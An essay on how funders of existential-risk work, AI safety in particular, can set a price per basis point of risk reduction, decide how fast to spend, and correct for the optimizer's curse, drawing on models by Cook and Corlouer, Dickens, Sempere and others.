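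Work that makes later spending more effective can justify a higher price too. Suppose a $10 million training programme directly removes 0.02 basis points of risk. Counting only that direct effect, it costs $500 million per basis point, which looks too expensive. Its graduates also reduce the price of a basis point next year from $200 million to $190 million, and the funder plans to spend $200 million then. That money will buy about 1.05 basis points instead of one. Even with a 2% chance that the money comes too late, the programme removes about 0.07 basis points in total, at about $140 million per basis point.

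*We need unhobbled donors* makes a similar case for giving early to AI safety. New organisations need time to train staff and earn policymakers' trust, and early funders can influence which policies advocates fight for. Donors who become rich later may not be ready to give before the critical period. The post concludes that giving too early is a much smaller mistake than giving too late. This argument is persuasive for an organisation that needs years to become useful, but less so for a project that anyone could start in a month.

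The bar should be tighter if the funder expects better projects next year, as Cotra reasoned in 2021 when she preferred to save the marginal dollar. It should also be tighter if the funder expects to learn which of today's projects are good, which is why Zhang favoured only urgent projects at about $300 million per basis point.

Suppose a project is equally likely to cost $200 million or $600 million per basis point. Averaging the yields gives one basis point per $300 million. A year of research would reveal the true cost, and the funder's other projects next year will cost $350 million per basis point. (This example omits *r* and *q* for simplicity.) If the project will be gone next year, the funder should fund it now, because $300 million is better than $350 million later. If the project will still be available, the funder can wait for the research, then buy at $200 million half the time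 and at $350 million otherwise. That averages to about $255 million per basis point, so it should wait. Research has no benefit if the estimate is already reliable, which fits Zhang's willingness to fund resilient projects at $100 million without further study.

### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

A funder that plans years ahead needs a spending schedule, because what it spends this year affects what it can do in every later year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculates such schedules. It treats all the money set aside for AI risk as belonging to one funder, who wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

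Each year the funder spends some of its capital on research and some on influence over how people develop AI, and invests the rest. The probability of success rises along an S-shaped curve with the research and influence the funder has accumulated when AGI arrives. Extra effort achieves little when the funder is badly unprepared, a lot when it is moderately prepared, and little again once success is nearly certain.

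The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. A discount rate of 2% a year allows for other disasters that would make the work useless. Doubling a year's spending on research produces only 23% more research that year, and doubling spending on influence produces only 15% more influence. Influence also loses half its value in about three years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

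Cook and Corlouer then varied the date of AGI and the difficulty of making it safe. They defined difficulty partly by the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately, which was 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard one. The table gives the share of capital that the funder should spend each year until 2030. The figure in brackets is the improvement over spending a constant 4% a year.

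| Difficulty | AGI by 2030 (median) | AGI by 2040 (median) | AGI by 2050 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 8% (6% better) | 5% (2% better) |

Funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time, according to Cook and Corlouer. The best schedules were also usually 5% to 15% better than spending only the investment returns and leaving the capital intact. (Their summary gives the improvement over a projection of current spending as 15% to 50%, which doesn't match the figures in their own table.)

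These rates imply a much looser bar. If a funder raises its annual spending from 3% to 12% of its capital, the last dollar it spends on research that year becomes about 2.6 times less productive, because the model has diminishing returns. Other things being equal, a bar of $100 million per basis point would loosen to about $260 million for research and $300 million for influence.

The model also implies a price per basis point, although Cook and Corlouer don't calculate one. In one test, raising the initial capital from $4 billion to $4.4 billion increased the discounted chance of success from 31.7% to 33.2%. That is 150 basis points for $400 million, or about $2.7 million per basis point, which is lower than nearly every estimate based on the field's record. But they tell users to enter their odds for worlds where effort can change the outcome. If only one world in ten is like that, the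 price is $27 million. This adjustment doesn't affect the recommended spending schedule, because it reduces the benefit of spending in every year by the same proportion.

### How much to trust the recommended rates

The model has around 40 inputs that users can change. Cook chose the default values and reported thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". His estimate of the available money started from $32.3 billion for effective altruism as a whole, of which $17 billion was Bankman-Fried's. Bankman-Fried lost that fortune within weeks of publication. In the model, a poorer funder should save more of its money, because it needs more capital to reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve.

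Cook and Corlouer thought their biggest omission was research that the funder doesn't pay for. If academics and companies will do most of the research anyway, it hardly matters when the funder spends. They also assumed that the returns to spending stay constant over time, although they thought funders in 2022 were short of projects and of people to assess them. If funders can build up that capacity, each dollar will achieve more later, which is a reason to spend more slowly at first.

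One reviewer doubted the assumption of a single funder. Someone who controls only part of the money has to predict how other donors will respond, which turns the problem into a game that is much harder to solve. The reviewer also found mistakes that they thought made the numerical conclusions unreliable. For example, the value of last-minute spending, after a warning that AGI is close, depended on whether the user entered money in dollars or in millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assume no last-minute spending, so this error shouldn't affect them.

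Another reader thought that spending so much faster would clearly be a bad idea and wondered which part of the model was wrong. The reader suggested that the model might be wrong to assume an endless supply of slightly worse projects, since funders may already have paid for everything that does more good than harm. The reader also suggested that lavish spending might damage the movement's reputation. Either problem would limit the bar in a way the model leaves out.

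Cook later ran the model with ranges instead of single values for nearly all the inputs. The best fixed spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He based this on few samples and warned against relying on it too heavily. Still, for a funder that is unsure when AGI will arrive, these rates are a better guide than the 35%. They were above what funders were spending then, but by much less than the main results suggest.

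### Why Dickens recommends spending more slowly

A year earlier, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) had also modelled a single pot of money for AI safety. Once a decade, the donors in the model decide how much to spend on research, and they invest the rest. Humanity survives if they have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives; otherwise everyone dies. Nobody knows in advance how much research is enough.

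Under the model, donors should spend at most 3% a year if the median arrival date is 2050. If the median is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% afterwards. If it is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. As in Cook and Corlouer's model, donors should spend faster when timelines are shorter, but these rates are much lower even for similar timelines. Cook and Corlouer recommend 25% to 35% a year when AGI is eight years away.

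The most likely reason is that Dickens's donors value the money they have left after AGI arrives, so they accept a slightly higher risk of extinction in exchange for more capital afterwards. In an earlier version of his model, leftover money had no value, and the donors spent a much larger share of the budget each decade, in some cases all of it at once. Cook and Corlouer's funder also cares only about success, not leftover money.

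William Kiely objected to this feature of Dickens's model. He argued that if a friendly AGI can protect humanity from all later risks, the future will be astronomically valuable however much money donors have left, so they should maximise the chance of reaching that future. Dickens answered that he wasn't sure what the world would be like after AGI. He had wanted to test whether short timelines still favour faster spending when donors can spend money on something else, and found that they do. For a funder that wants as many basis points as possible, Kiely's objection is right, and Dickens's rates are too low.

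The two models also treat diminishing returns differently. Dickens assumes that donors can instantly turn any sum into research, so they lose no efficiency by waiting until AGI is close. Cook and Corlouer's funder gets much less from a large sum if it spends it all in one year, so it has to spread its spending out. Cook and Corlouer's assumption is more realistic for a field that has to recruit and train people. Dickens himself thought longtermists were more likely than not spending too slowly.

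He also applied his model to people instead of money. Under that model, if the field had 1% of the workers it needed, could grow by 20% a year through recruitment, and expected AGI around 2050, everyone should recruit until 2050 and only then begin research. That plan is an extreme case of prioritizing work that compounds, and it would leave the field unprepared if AGI came early.

### Patient donors and impatient donors

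Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studies donors who want to fund the same thing but differ in how much they prefer benefits that come sooner. Trammell finds that even a small difference can change their behaviour completely. In the simplest cases, the patient donors spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later. According to an earlier abstract, patient funders invest everything they have "for substantial lengths of time".

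For example, an impatient donor might have $150 million and a patient donor $50 million. The impatient donor wants three-quarters of the combined $200 million spent this decade, while the patient donor wants half spent. If the impatient donor spends all $150 million now, that is already more than the patient donor wants spent this decade, so the patient donor saves its $50 million for the next. The impatient donor gets the division it wanted because it moved first and the patient donor can't take the money back. If the patient donor instead gave $10 million now, the impatient donor could cut its own spending by $10 million, leaving this decade's total unchanged.

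People who want to prevent existential catastrophe may differ more in when they expect the danger than in how patient they are. A donor who expects AGI in three years will behave much like Trammell's impatient donor, and a donor who expects it in thirty can leave the urgent projects to the first. The second donor's bar today should then be stricter than if it were the only funder. This division of labour fails if AGI arrives much sooner than the donors with long timelines expect, because most of their money will still be unspent.

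The usual argument for patience is that investments grow faster than the cost of doing good. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that nobody has a simple model or empirical finding for how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. This change is the relation between *P*₀ and *P*₁ in the formula, so donors can't tell from high investment returns alone whether they should wait.

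### Does money matter most if AGI comes soon?

People who expect AGI soon often argue that work on AI risk can achieve most in the next few years, because the danger is greater and fewer people are working on it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, disputes this for funders in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). It compares how much good a given effort would do in worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each world is.

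In the 2027 scenario, donors would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully, because new projects and researchers take time to get started. By 2035, they could build up more organisations. AI progress would probably also be slower, which might give donors an extended period in which to pay for research by human-level AIs still under human control. But other funders and governments would also be spending more, leaving fewer cheap opportunities. Forethought concludes that skilled people who can do direct work now should focus on short timelines, while funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

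A single price per basis point does not account for the possibility that a basis point is worth more in some worlds than in others. Two researchers estimated that if humanity avoided an AI takeover, the future would be 29% and 54% better in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world. Their main worry about early AGI was that a handful of people would seize control of the world. A funder that accepts these estimates and would pay $200 million to remove a basis point of takeover risk in the 2035 world should pay only $130 million to $155 million in the 2027 world.

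The estimates are weak evidence for such an adjustment. The researchers described several of their inputs as "illegible guesses" and said they might easily have reached the opposite ranking on a different day. They also put the future's value 55% to 90% higher in the 2035 world than in the 2045 one, mainly because they expected authoritarian countries to have more influence by 2045. The limit on how much money a field can absorb in a year doesn't depend on those guesses, and it is the stronger reason for a funder not to spend everything at once.

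### Saving for the intelligence explosion

The philosopher Will MacAskill, a senior research fellow at Forethought, argues that large donors should save most of their money for the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast with his colleague Tom Davidson, he suggests that investments could plausibly return 10 to 100 times their value. Donors could then pay AI systems to do work that they cannot find enough people to do today. He therefore rejects the idea that donors must spend everything before AGI arrives.

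In the formula, such returns can outweigh a large chance that the money comes too late. Suppose money grows tenfold but has a 50% chance of coming too late, and a basis point costs $1 billion by then. The bar today is then $200 million. If money grows a hundredfold, the bar is only $20 million, and funders should refuse nearly everything they now support. But if other donors' money raises the future price to $10 billion, the two bars rise to $2 billion and $200 million.

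Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, objects mainly on these grounds. According to the post, MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029, while his critics favour 30% to 50%. Counted from the date of the post, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% of the current budget a year, and his critics' is 9% to 15%.

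Carol N points out that many future donors already own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, so their wealth will grow along with that of anyone who invests in AI now. In the post's example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the $1 billion has become $10 billion, the $100 billion a year expected from other AI fortunes will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor's share will be only 1%. The example assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of funding.

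Share prices in 2026 have already moved this way. Pillai (2026), in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, values the 5% of Anthropic's shares that will go to a public benefit fund at $48 billion. That implies a company worth $960 billion, about two and a half times its valuation in February. Someone who held the shares over those months made a large gain, but the founders' pledges grew in value at the same rate.

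The example probably exaggerates the competition, because most of the new money may go to other causes. Berger estimated that gifts after the AI listings would total $40 billion a year. Tenfold growth would make that $400 billion. If only 2.5% of that, or $10 billion, went to the projects the patient donor wanted to support, the donor would still have half of the relevant funding. If a larger share went to those projects, giving now would be better. The argument therefore depends as much on how much AI company staff will care about existential risk as on how fast their shares will rise.

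Predictions about those staff have a poor record so far. In December 2025, Dickens guessed a 50% chance that Anthropic would never list its shares, but the company has since listed them. Another commenter on Kaufman's post expected many of its newly rich employees to find reasons to keep money they had meant to give away.

The two sides also have different goals for the money. One commenter on Carol N's post noted that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives could differ enormously in value, so he puts more weight on improving those futures than on preventing extinction. The best time to influence them may be during the intelligence explosion. Waiting is riskier for a funder buying basis points of risk reduction, because an AI takeover could happen before it has spent its savings.

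MacAskill does support some giving now. According to Carol N, he thinks current opportunities might absorb hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that the best uses of money are often those that help a donor give well later. Carol N replies that most ordinary grants already help with this, since they build organisations and show funders what works. MacAskill also worries that his argument for waiting would fail if large-scale philanthropy depends on real-world experience that AI labour cannot speed up. He and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who can still give to projects too small to absorb a large fortune.

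Coefficient Giving is already spending faster than MacAskill recommends. Its expected 2026 commitments to AI safety and biosecurity equal about 11% of half of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth (half being $10.5 billion), although those commitments include other donors' money and some grants cover several years.

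## Using a price per basis point to judge a grant

A funder multiplies its price per basis point by the number of basis points of existential risk it expects a project to remove. The result is the most it should pay for the project. The same multiplication can set a spending limit for a whole problem before anyone has proposed a project.

### Caps on whole problems

Zhang wanted a price partly so that researchers could set such limits. The table below applies two prices to Ord's estimates of risk this century.

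| Danger | Risk this century | In basis points | Cap at $100 million per bp | Cap at $1 billion per bp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | $1 million | $10 million |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| All existential risk | 1 in 6 | 1,667 | $167 billion | $1.67 trillion |

At $100 million per basis point, paying one researcher $100,000 a year would reach the spending cap for asteroids in ten years. The caps are less useful for large risks, because nobody in this field has $167 billion to give and the cheap projects would run out long before anyone had spent that much.

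A cap is also only as reliable as the risk estimate behind it. Grilo puts the risk of human extinction from asteroids and comets at 2.2 × 10^-14 a year. That is 2.2 × 10^-8 bp over a century, so at $100 million per basis point, removing all of it would be worth $2.20. Ord's figure is about 450,000 times as high. It covers other existential catastrophes as well as extinction, but that can hardly explain so large a difference. A danger's cap can also be too low if that danger makes others worse. For example, if climate change added 5 bp to the risk from nuclear war, the cap for climate change would rise by half.

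Zhang's $100,000 asteroid project would remove 0.001 bp. That exactly meets a price of $100 million per basis point and leaves nothing for finding and checking the project. Suppose a funder spends $5,000 of staff time on each proposal and accepts one in ten. That is $50,000 of checking for every grant, so grants like this one really cost $150 million per basis point. The same $50,000 would add only half a percent to the cost of a $10 million grant. (Once the funder has checked a project, that money is gone and shouldn't count against the grant. It matters when the funder decides whether to consider such small grants at all.)

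### Sempere's three-part rule

In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere turns his three thresholds into a rule for grants. A funder should eagerly fund a project if its cost per basis point is lower than all the available money divided by all the risk. It should also fund a project that costs less per basis point than technical AI safety research, though donors can adjust this threshold to their own preferences. It should definitely reject a project that costs more per basis point than the largest effort humanity could realistically make.

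Sempere's simulations give several possible values for each threshold, depending on which average a funder uses.

| Decision | Mean price per bp | Median price per bp | Price from the mean yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund eagerly if cheaper than | $5.4 million | $4.2 million | $3.5 million |
| Fund if cheaper than | $94 billion | $27 million | $7.4 million |
| Reject if dearer than | $6.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $1.5 billion |

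The rule contradicts itself when it uses mean prices. A project that cost $20 billion per basis point would be cheaper than AI safety research, so the funder should accept it, but it would also cost more than the rejection limit, so the funder should reject it. Using medians or mean yields avoids the contradiction, and a funder with a fixed sum to spend should use the mean yields in the last column.

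A hypothetical $2 million grant would help DNA manufacturers screen orders for dangerous sequences. An analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that it achieves nothing, a 30% chance that it removes 0.05 bp, and a 10% chance that it removes 0.4 bp. On average it removes 0.055 bp, at about $36 million per basis point. An applicant who described only the best case could claim a price of $5 million per basis point, which would make the grant look more cost-effective than AI safety research.

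According to the last column, a $2 million grant would have to remove 0.58 bp of risk to deserve eager funding and 0.27 bp to match AI safety research. The screening grant removes much less than either, though about 40 times the 0.0013 bp below which the funder should reject it outright. Under Sempere's rule, the funder should therefore give the $2 million to AI safety research instead.

That conclusion depends heavily on Sempere's model of AI safety, the least certain of his three models. If it is five times too optimistic, the two uses of the money are about equally good. If AI safety can't absorb more money, that alternative isn't available, and the screening grant is easily good enough for a funder that would pay $100 million per basis point.

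Rejecting a grant requires much less precision. The analyst can skip detailed research if $2 million could not plausibly lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 7.6 million.

### The optimizer's curse

The analyst's estimate of 0.055 bp may be wrong. A funder that compares many projects and picks those with the best estimates will tend to pick projects whose estimates are too optimistic. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

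The forum page *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example with three options that are all truly worth zero. The estimate of each option's value is right on average, with a standard deviation of one. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because choosing the highest introduces a bias that the individual estimates don't have.

The same thing happens with prices. Suppose a funder with a bar of $100 million per basis point considers ten projects that each really cost $200 million per basis point. Its estimate for each project is equally likely to be the true price, half of it or double it. There is a 98% chance that at least one project appears to meet the bar, and on average 3.3 of them do. The funder will pay for those and remove half as much risk as it expected.

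The problem is worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. One forum user simulated a choice among 30 charities that were equally good on average, with estimation errors four times as large for half of them. The charity with the highest estimate came from the less reliable half 93% of the time. Choosing the charity with the highest estimate in the more reliable half instead saved nearly twice as many lives. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that effective altruists might make this mistake when comparing causes, because they know much less about the value of AI safety research than about the short-term benefits of giving people cash.

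Smith and Winkler recommend standard Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what the funder would have expected beforehand. In the simplest version,

corrected yield = *w* × estimated yield + (1 − *w*) × typical yield

where *w* = 1/(1 + (*e*/*s*)²). Here *e* is the standard deviation of the errors, and *s* is the standard deviation of the true yields of similar projects. If the errors are small, *w* is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes. If they are large, the corrected figure stays close to the typical yield.

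Suppose a typical project removes 4 bp per $1 billion, or one basis point for $250 million. The funder is comparing the screening grant with an established project that looks more expensive but has better evidence.

| | Screening grant | Established project |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost per bp | $36 million | $80 million |
| Estimated yield per $1 billion | 27.5 bp | 12.5 bp |
| Size of errors relative to true differences (*e*/*s*) | 2 | 0.5 |
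| Weight on the estimate (*w*) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corrected yield per $1 billion | 8.7 bp | 10.8 bp |
| Corrected cost per bp | $115 million | $93 million |

If the funder's bar is $100 million and it takes the estimates at face value, it will fund both and prefer the screening grant. After the correction, only the established project meets the bar.

This correction allows for mistakes in the estimate, not for the chance that the project fails. If a funder has good reason to believe that a project has a 10% chance of removing 10 bp, it should value the project as highly as one that will certainly remove 1 bp, unless it dislikes risk for its own sake. If the analyst has already accounted for how rarely such projects succeed, correcting for that again would double-count it.

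This is why Zhang was willing to pay $100 million per basis point only for projects with "resilient" estimates, which need little or no correction. He also had the optimizer's curse in mind when he raised his prices to allow for the chance that he had overrated the project he started from.

In practice, *w* is very hard to choose for existential risk. Nobody has found out how much risk a past grant removed, so nobody can measure how large the errors usually are or how much the true yields vary. If a few projects are hundreds of times better than the rest, a very high estimate is more likely to be right and needs less correction. Errors that all the estimates share, such as the same mistaken figure for total AI risk, also distort the choice between projects less.

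GiveWell reduces its estimate for deworming to 13% of what the main study implies, because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. A funder of existential risk projects has no such experiment, so its corrections will be rougher. It could at least ask two people to make separate estimates and compare them. A large gap would show that neither estimate is resilient, but close agreement could still result from shared assumptions.

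### Is a threshold necessary?

If every estimate is equally unreliable, the correction changes the prices but not the order of the projects. A funder that ranks projects and spends a fixed budget from the top would make the same grants with or without the correction. A funder that uses a price threshold without the correction could fund projects that should have failed the threshold. This supports the reader who thought SoGive could rank projects instead of using a threshold.

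An example supports Ericson's reply that a donor with a threshold knows when to save. Suppose a funder has $20 million and four applicants that need $5 million each, at $60 million, $90 million, $250 million and $900 million per basis point. It expects to find projects at $100 million per basis point next year. If it funds all four applicants now, it removes about 0.16 bp of risk. If it funds only the first two and saves the other $10 million for next year, it removes about 0.24 bp in total (ignoring investment returns and the risk of being too late).

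Ericson also considered donors who divide their money between causes in advance, perhaps according to how much they believe in each one. These donors need a separate threshold for each budget. Berger has written that the optimizer's curse is a problem for Coefficient Giving too, and that it is one of his reasons for dividing money among worldviews. Separate budgets limit how much money moves from one cause to another because of a very uncertain estimate.

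A threshold also lets people decide before they can see the whole list of projects. A grantmaker can use it to judge an application in March without knowing what will arrive in October. A researcher deciding whether to study asteroids may have no projects to rank yet, but can still compare the likely cost of the work with a cap of $1 million.

Still, a funder can't choose a sensible threshold without some idea of what projects cost. The reader who questioned SoGive's threshold suggested estimating the cost-effectiveness of real projects first, funding the best fraction of them in one year, and using the results to set a threshold for the next. If the funder thought there were many better projects it hadn't found, it could search harder before spending the rest. This seems the best way to combine ranking projects and setting a threshold, because the funder can use what it learns from the ranking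 to judge later grants. Open Philanthropy did something similar when it reset its longtermist bar in 2023.

### When basis points are not equally valuable

All of the methods so far treat every basis point as equally good. Stein-Perlman objected to this in the discussion of Zhang's question. He argued that funders should care about moving from a catastrophic future to a near-optimal one, rather than just avoiding a catastrophe before 2121. A basis point would then mean one ten-thousandth of that improvement.

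The change made little practical difference to Stein-Perlman because he expected that by 2121 humanity would either have suffered a catastrophe or be very likely to have an excellent future. Another forum user disagreed and thought many futures could be extremely good by today's standards but still more than 99% worse than the best possible one. If so, survival alone may achieve very little of what Stein-Perlman wanted to measure.

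For example, suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and the average future after survival is 40% as good as the best one. Removing one basis point of extinction risk would then gain 0.4 of Stein-Perlman's units. A project that raised the average quality of those futures from 40% to 40.01% would gain 0.9 units without reducing extinction risk. A funder that counted only extinction risk would reject the second project at any price.

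A simpler proposal in the same discussion was to set a price for reducing extinction risk alone, then decide separately how bad each other catastrophe is compared with extinction. If a funder would pay $100 million to reduce extinction risk by one basis point and thinks a permanent dictatorship would be 70% as bad, it should pay $70 million to reduce the risk of dictatorship by the same amount. This keeps the moral judgement separate from the estimate of risk, so people can disagree about one without redoing the other. It also makes Zhang's 50% cutoff unnecessary. A funder could use Stein-Perlman's units for projects that improve the future without preventing a catastrophe, though it would have to guess how good the best future could be.

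More fundamentally, Grilo doubts that averting extinction in the next few decades does much for the distant future. The usual calculation multiplies the reduction in risk by the value of the whole future. At the median price Grilo collected (about $460 million per basis point), and with a future of 1.4 × 10^52 lives, this implies that each dollar saves 3 × 10^39 lives. Grilo thinks this is wrong because the probability removed from extinction mostly goes to futures that are only slightly better, such as one in which the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049.

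He compares this to a pen that disappears from his desk while he is out of the room for ten minutes. At the speed of light it could be 180 million kilometres away, but it is much more likely to be somewhere in his home. He likewise thinks a project is much more likely to move probability to a nearby future than to an astronomically valuable one. He also points out that when researchers can accurately measure a charitable project's effects, those effects fade over years or decades.

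Owen Cotton-Barratt replied with an example in which somebody introduces a new risk that has a 1% chance of ending the universe immediately and otherwise changes nothing. This lowers the expected value of the future by 1%, so removing the risk must restore that 1%, however large the future is. Grilo agreed, but thought it would be practically impossible to remove such a sudden and total risk. That objection is about cost, and if a funder has found a way to remove such a risk for $100 million per basis point, the price already accounts for the difficulty.

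Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that medical care during birth can add decades to a life, although birth takes up only about 0.0001% of it. Grilo answered that the next year is a far smaller fraction of humanity's possible future than birth is of a life. Another reader, Larks, compared advanced AI to a single bullet. Protecting someone for the thousandth of a second in which it would have hit them can give them another fifty years, because nobody is likely to shoot at them again. Larks believed that humanity would likewise have to survive the arrival of advanced AI only once.

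Another commenter, tobycrisford, identified the assumption that Grilo's argument needs. If *p* is the chance of extinction this year and *U* is the value of the future after surviving it, the expected value of the future is (1 − *p*) × *U*. Reducing *p* by one basis point therefore adds 0.0001 × *U*. For the gain to be much smaller, preventing extinction this year would have to make extinction more likely in later years, given that humanity survives this one. Grilo accepted this. He didn't expect people to become worse at preventing extinction, but thought delaying it by a year was much easier than securing a very long future.

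Grilo gives no good reason to assume this for every project. A cure for a dangerous virus, for instance, doesn't make next year's nuclear war more likely. In tobycrisford's view, a better reason to doubt that risk reduction is astronomically cost-effective is that if humanity's future is likely to be very long, the risk in most centuries must be tiny, which leaves little to remove unless the present is unusually dangerous. Whether it is unusually dangerous is part of the disagreement over the time of perils.

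If Grilo were right and every basis point were worth less by the same factor, a funder committed to existential risk should still choose the same projects. Its choice would change only if some projects merely delay a catastrophe while others prevent it permanently. Suppose one project costs $50 million per basis point, but in 80% of the cases where it averts a catastrophe, another follows soon afterwards. A second project costs $150 million per basis point, but another catastrophe soon follows in only 10% of cases. A lasting basis point therefore costs $250 million through the first project and about $167 million through the second, so the second is the better choice.

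Measuring risk by century can hide this difference. A project that delays a catastrophe from 2098 to 2102 lowers the measured risk for this century but gives humanity only four more years. Some projects could also make the futures in which humanity survives worse. In the discussion of Grilo's post, the user finm suggested that the means of preventing extinction might rule out the best futures. If a project reduced extinction risk by one basis point but made the average surviving future 0.02% worse, a funder that valued the long-term future should not pay for it at any price.
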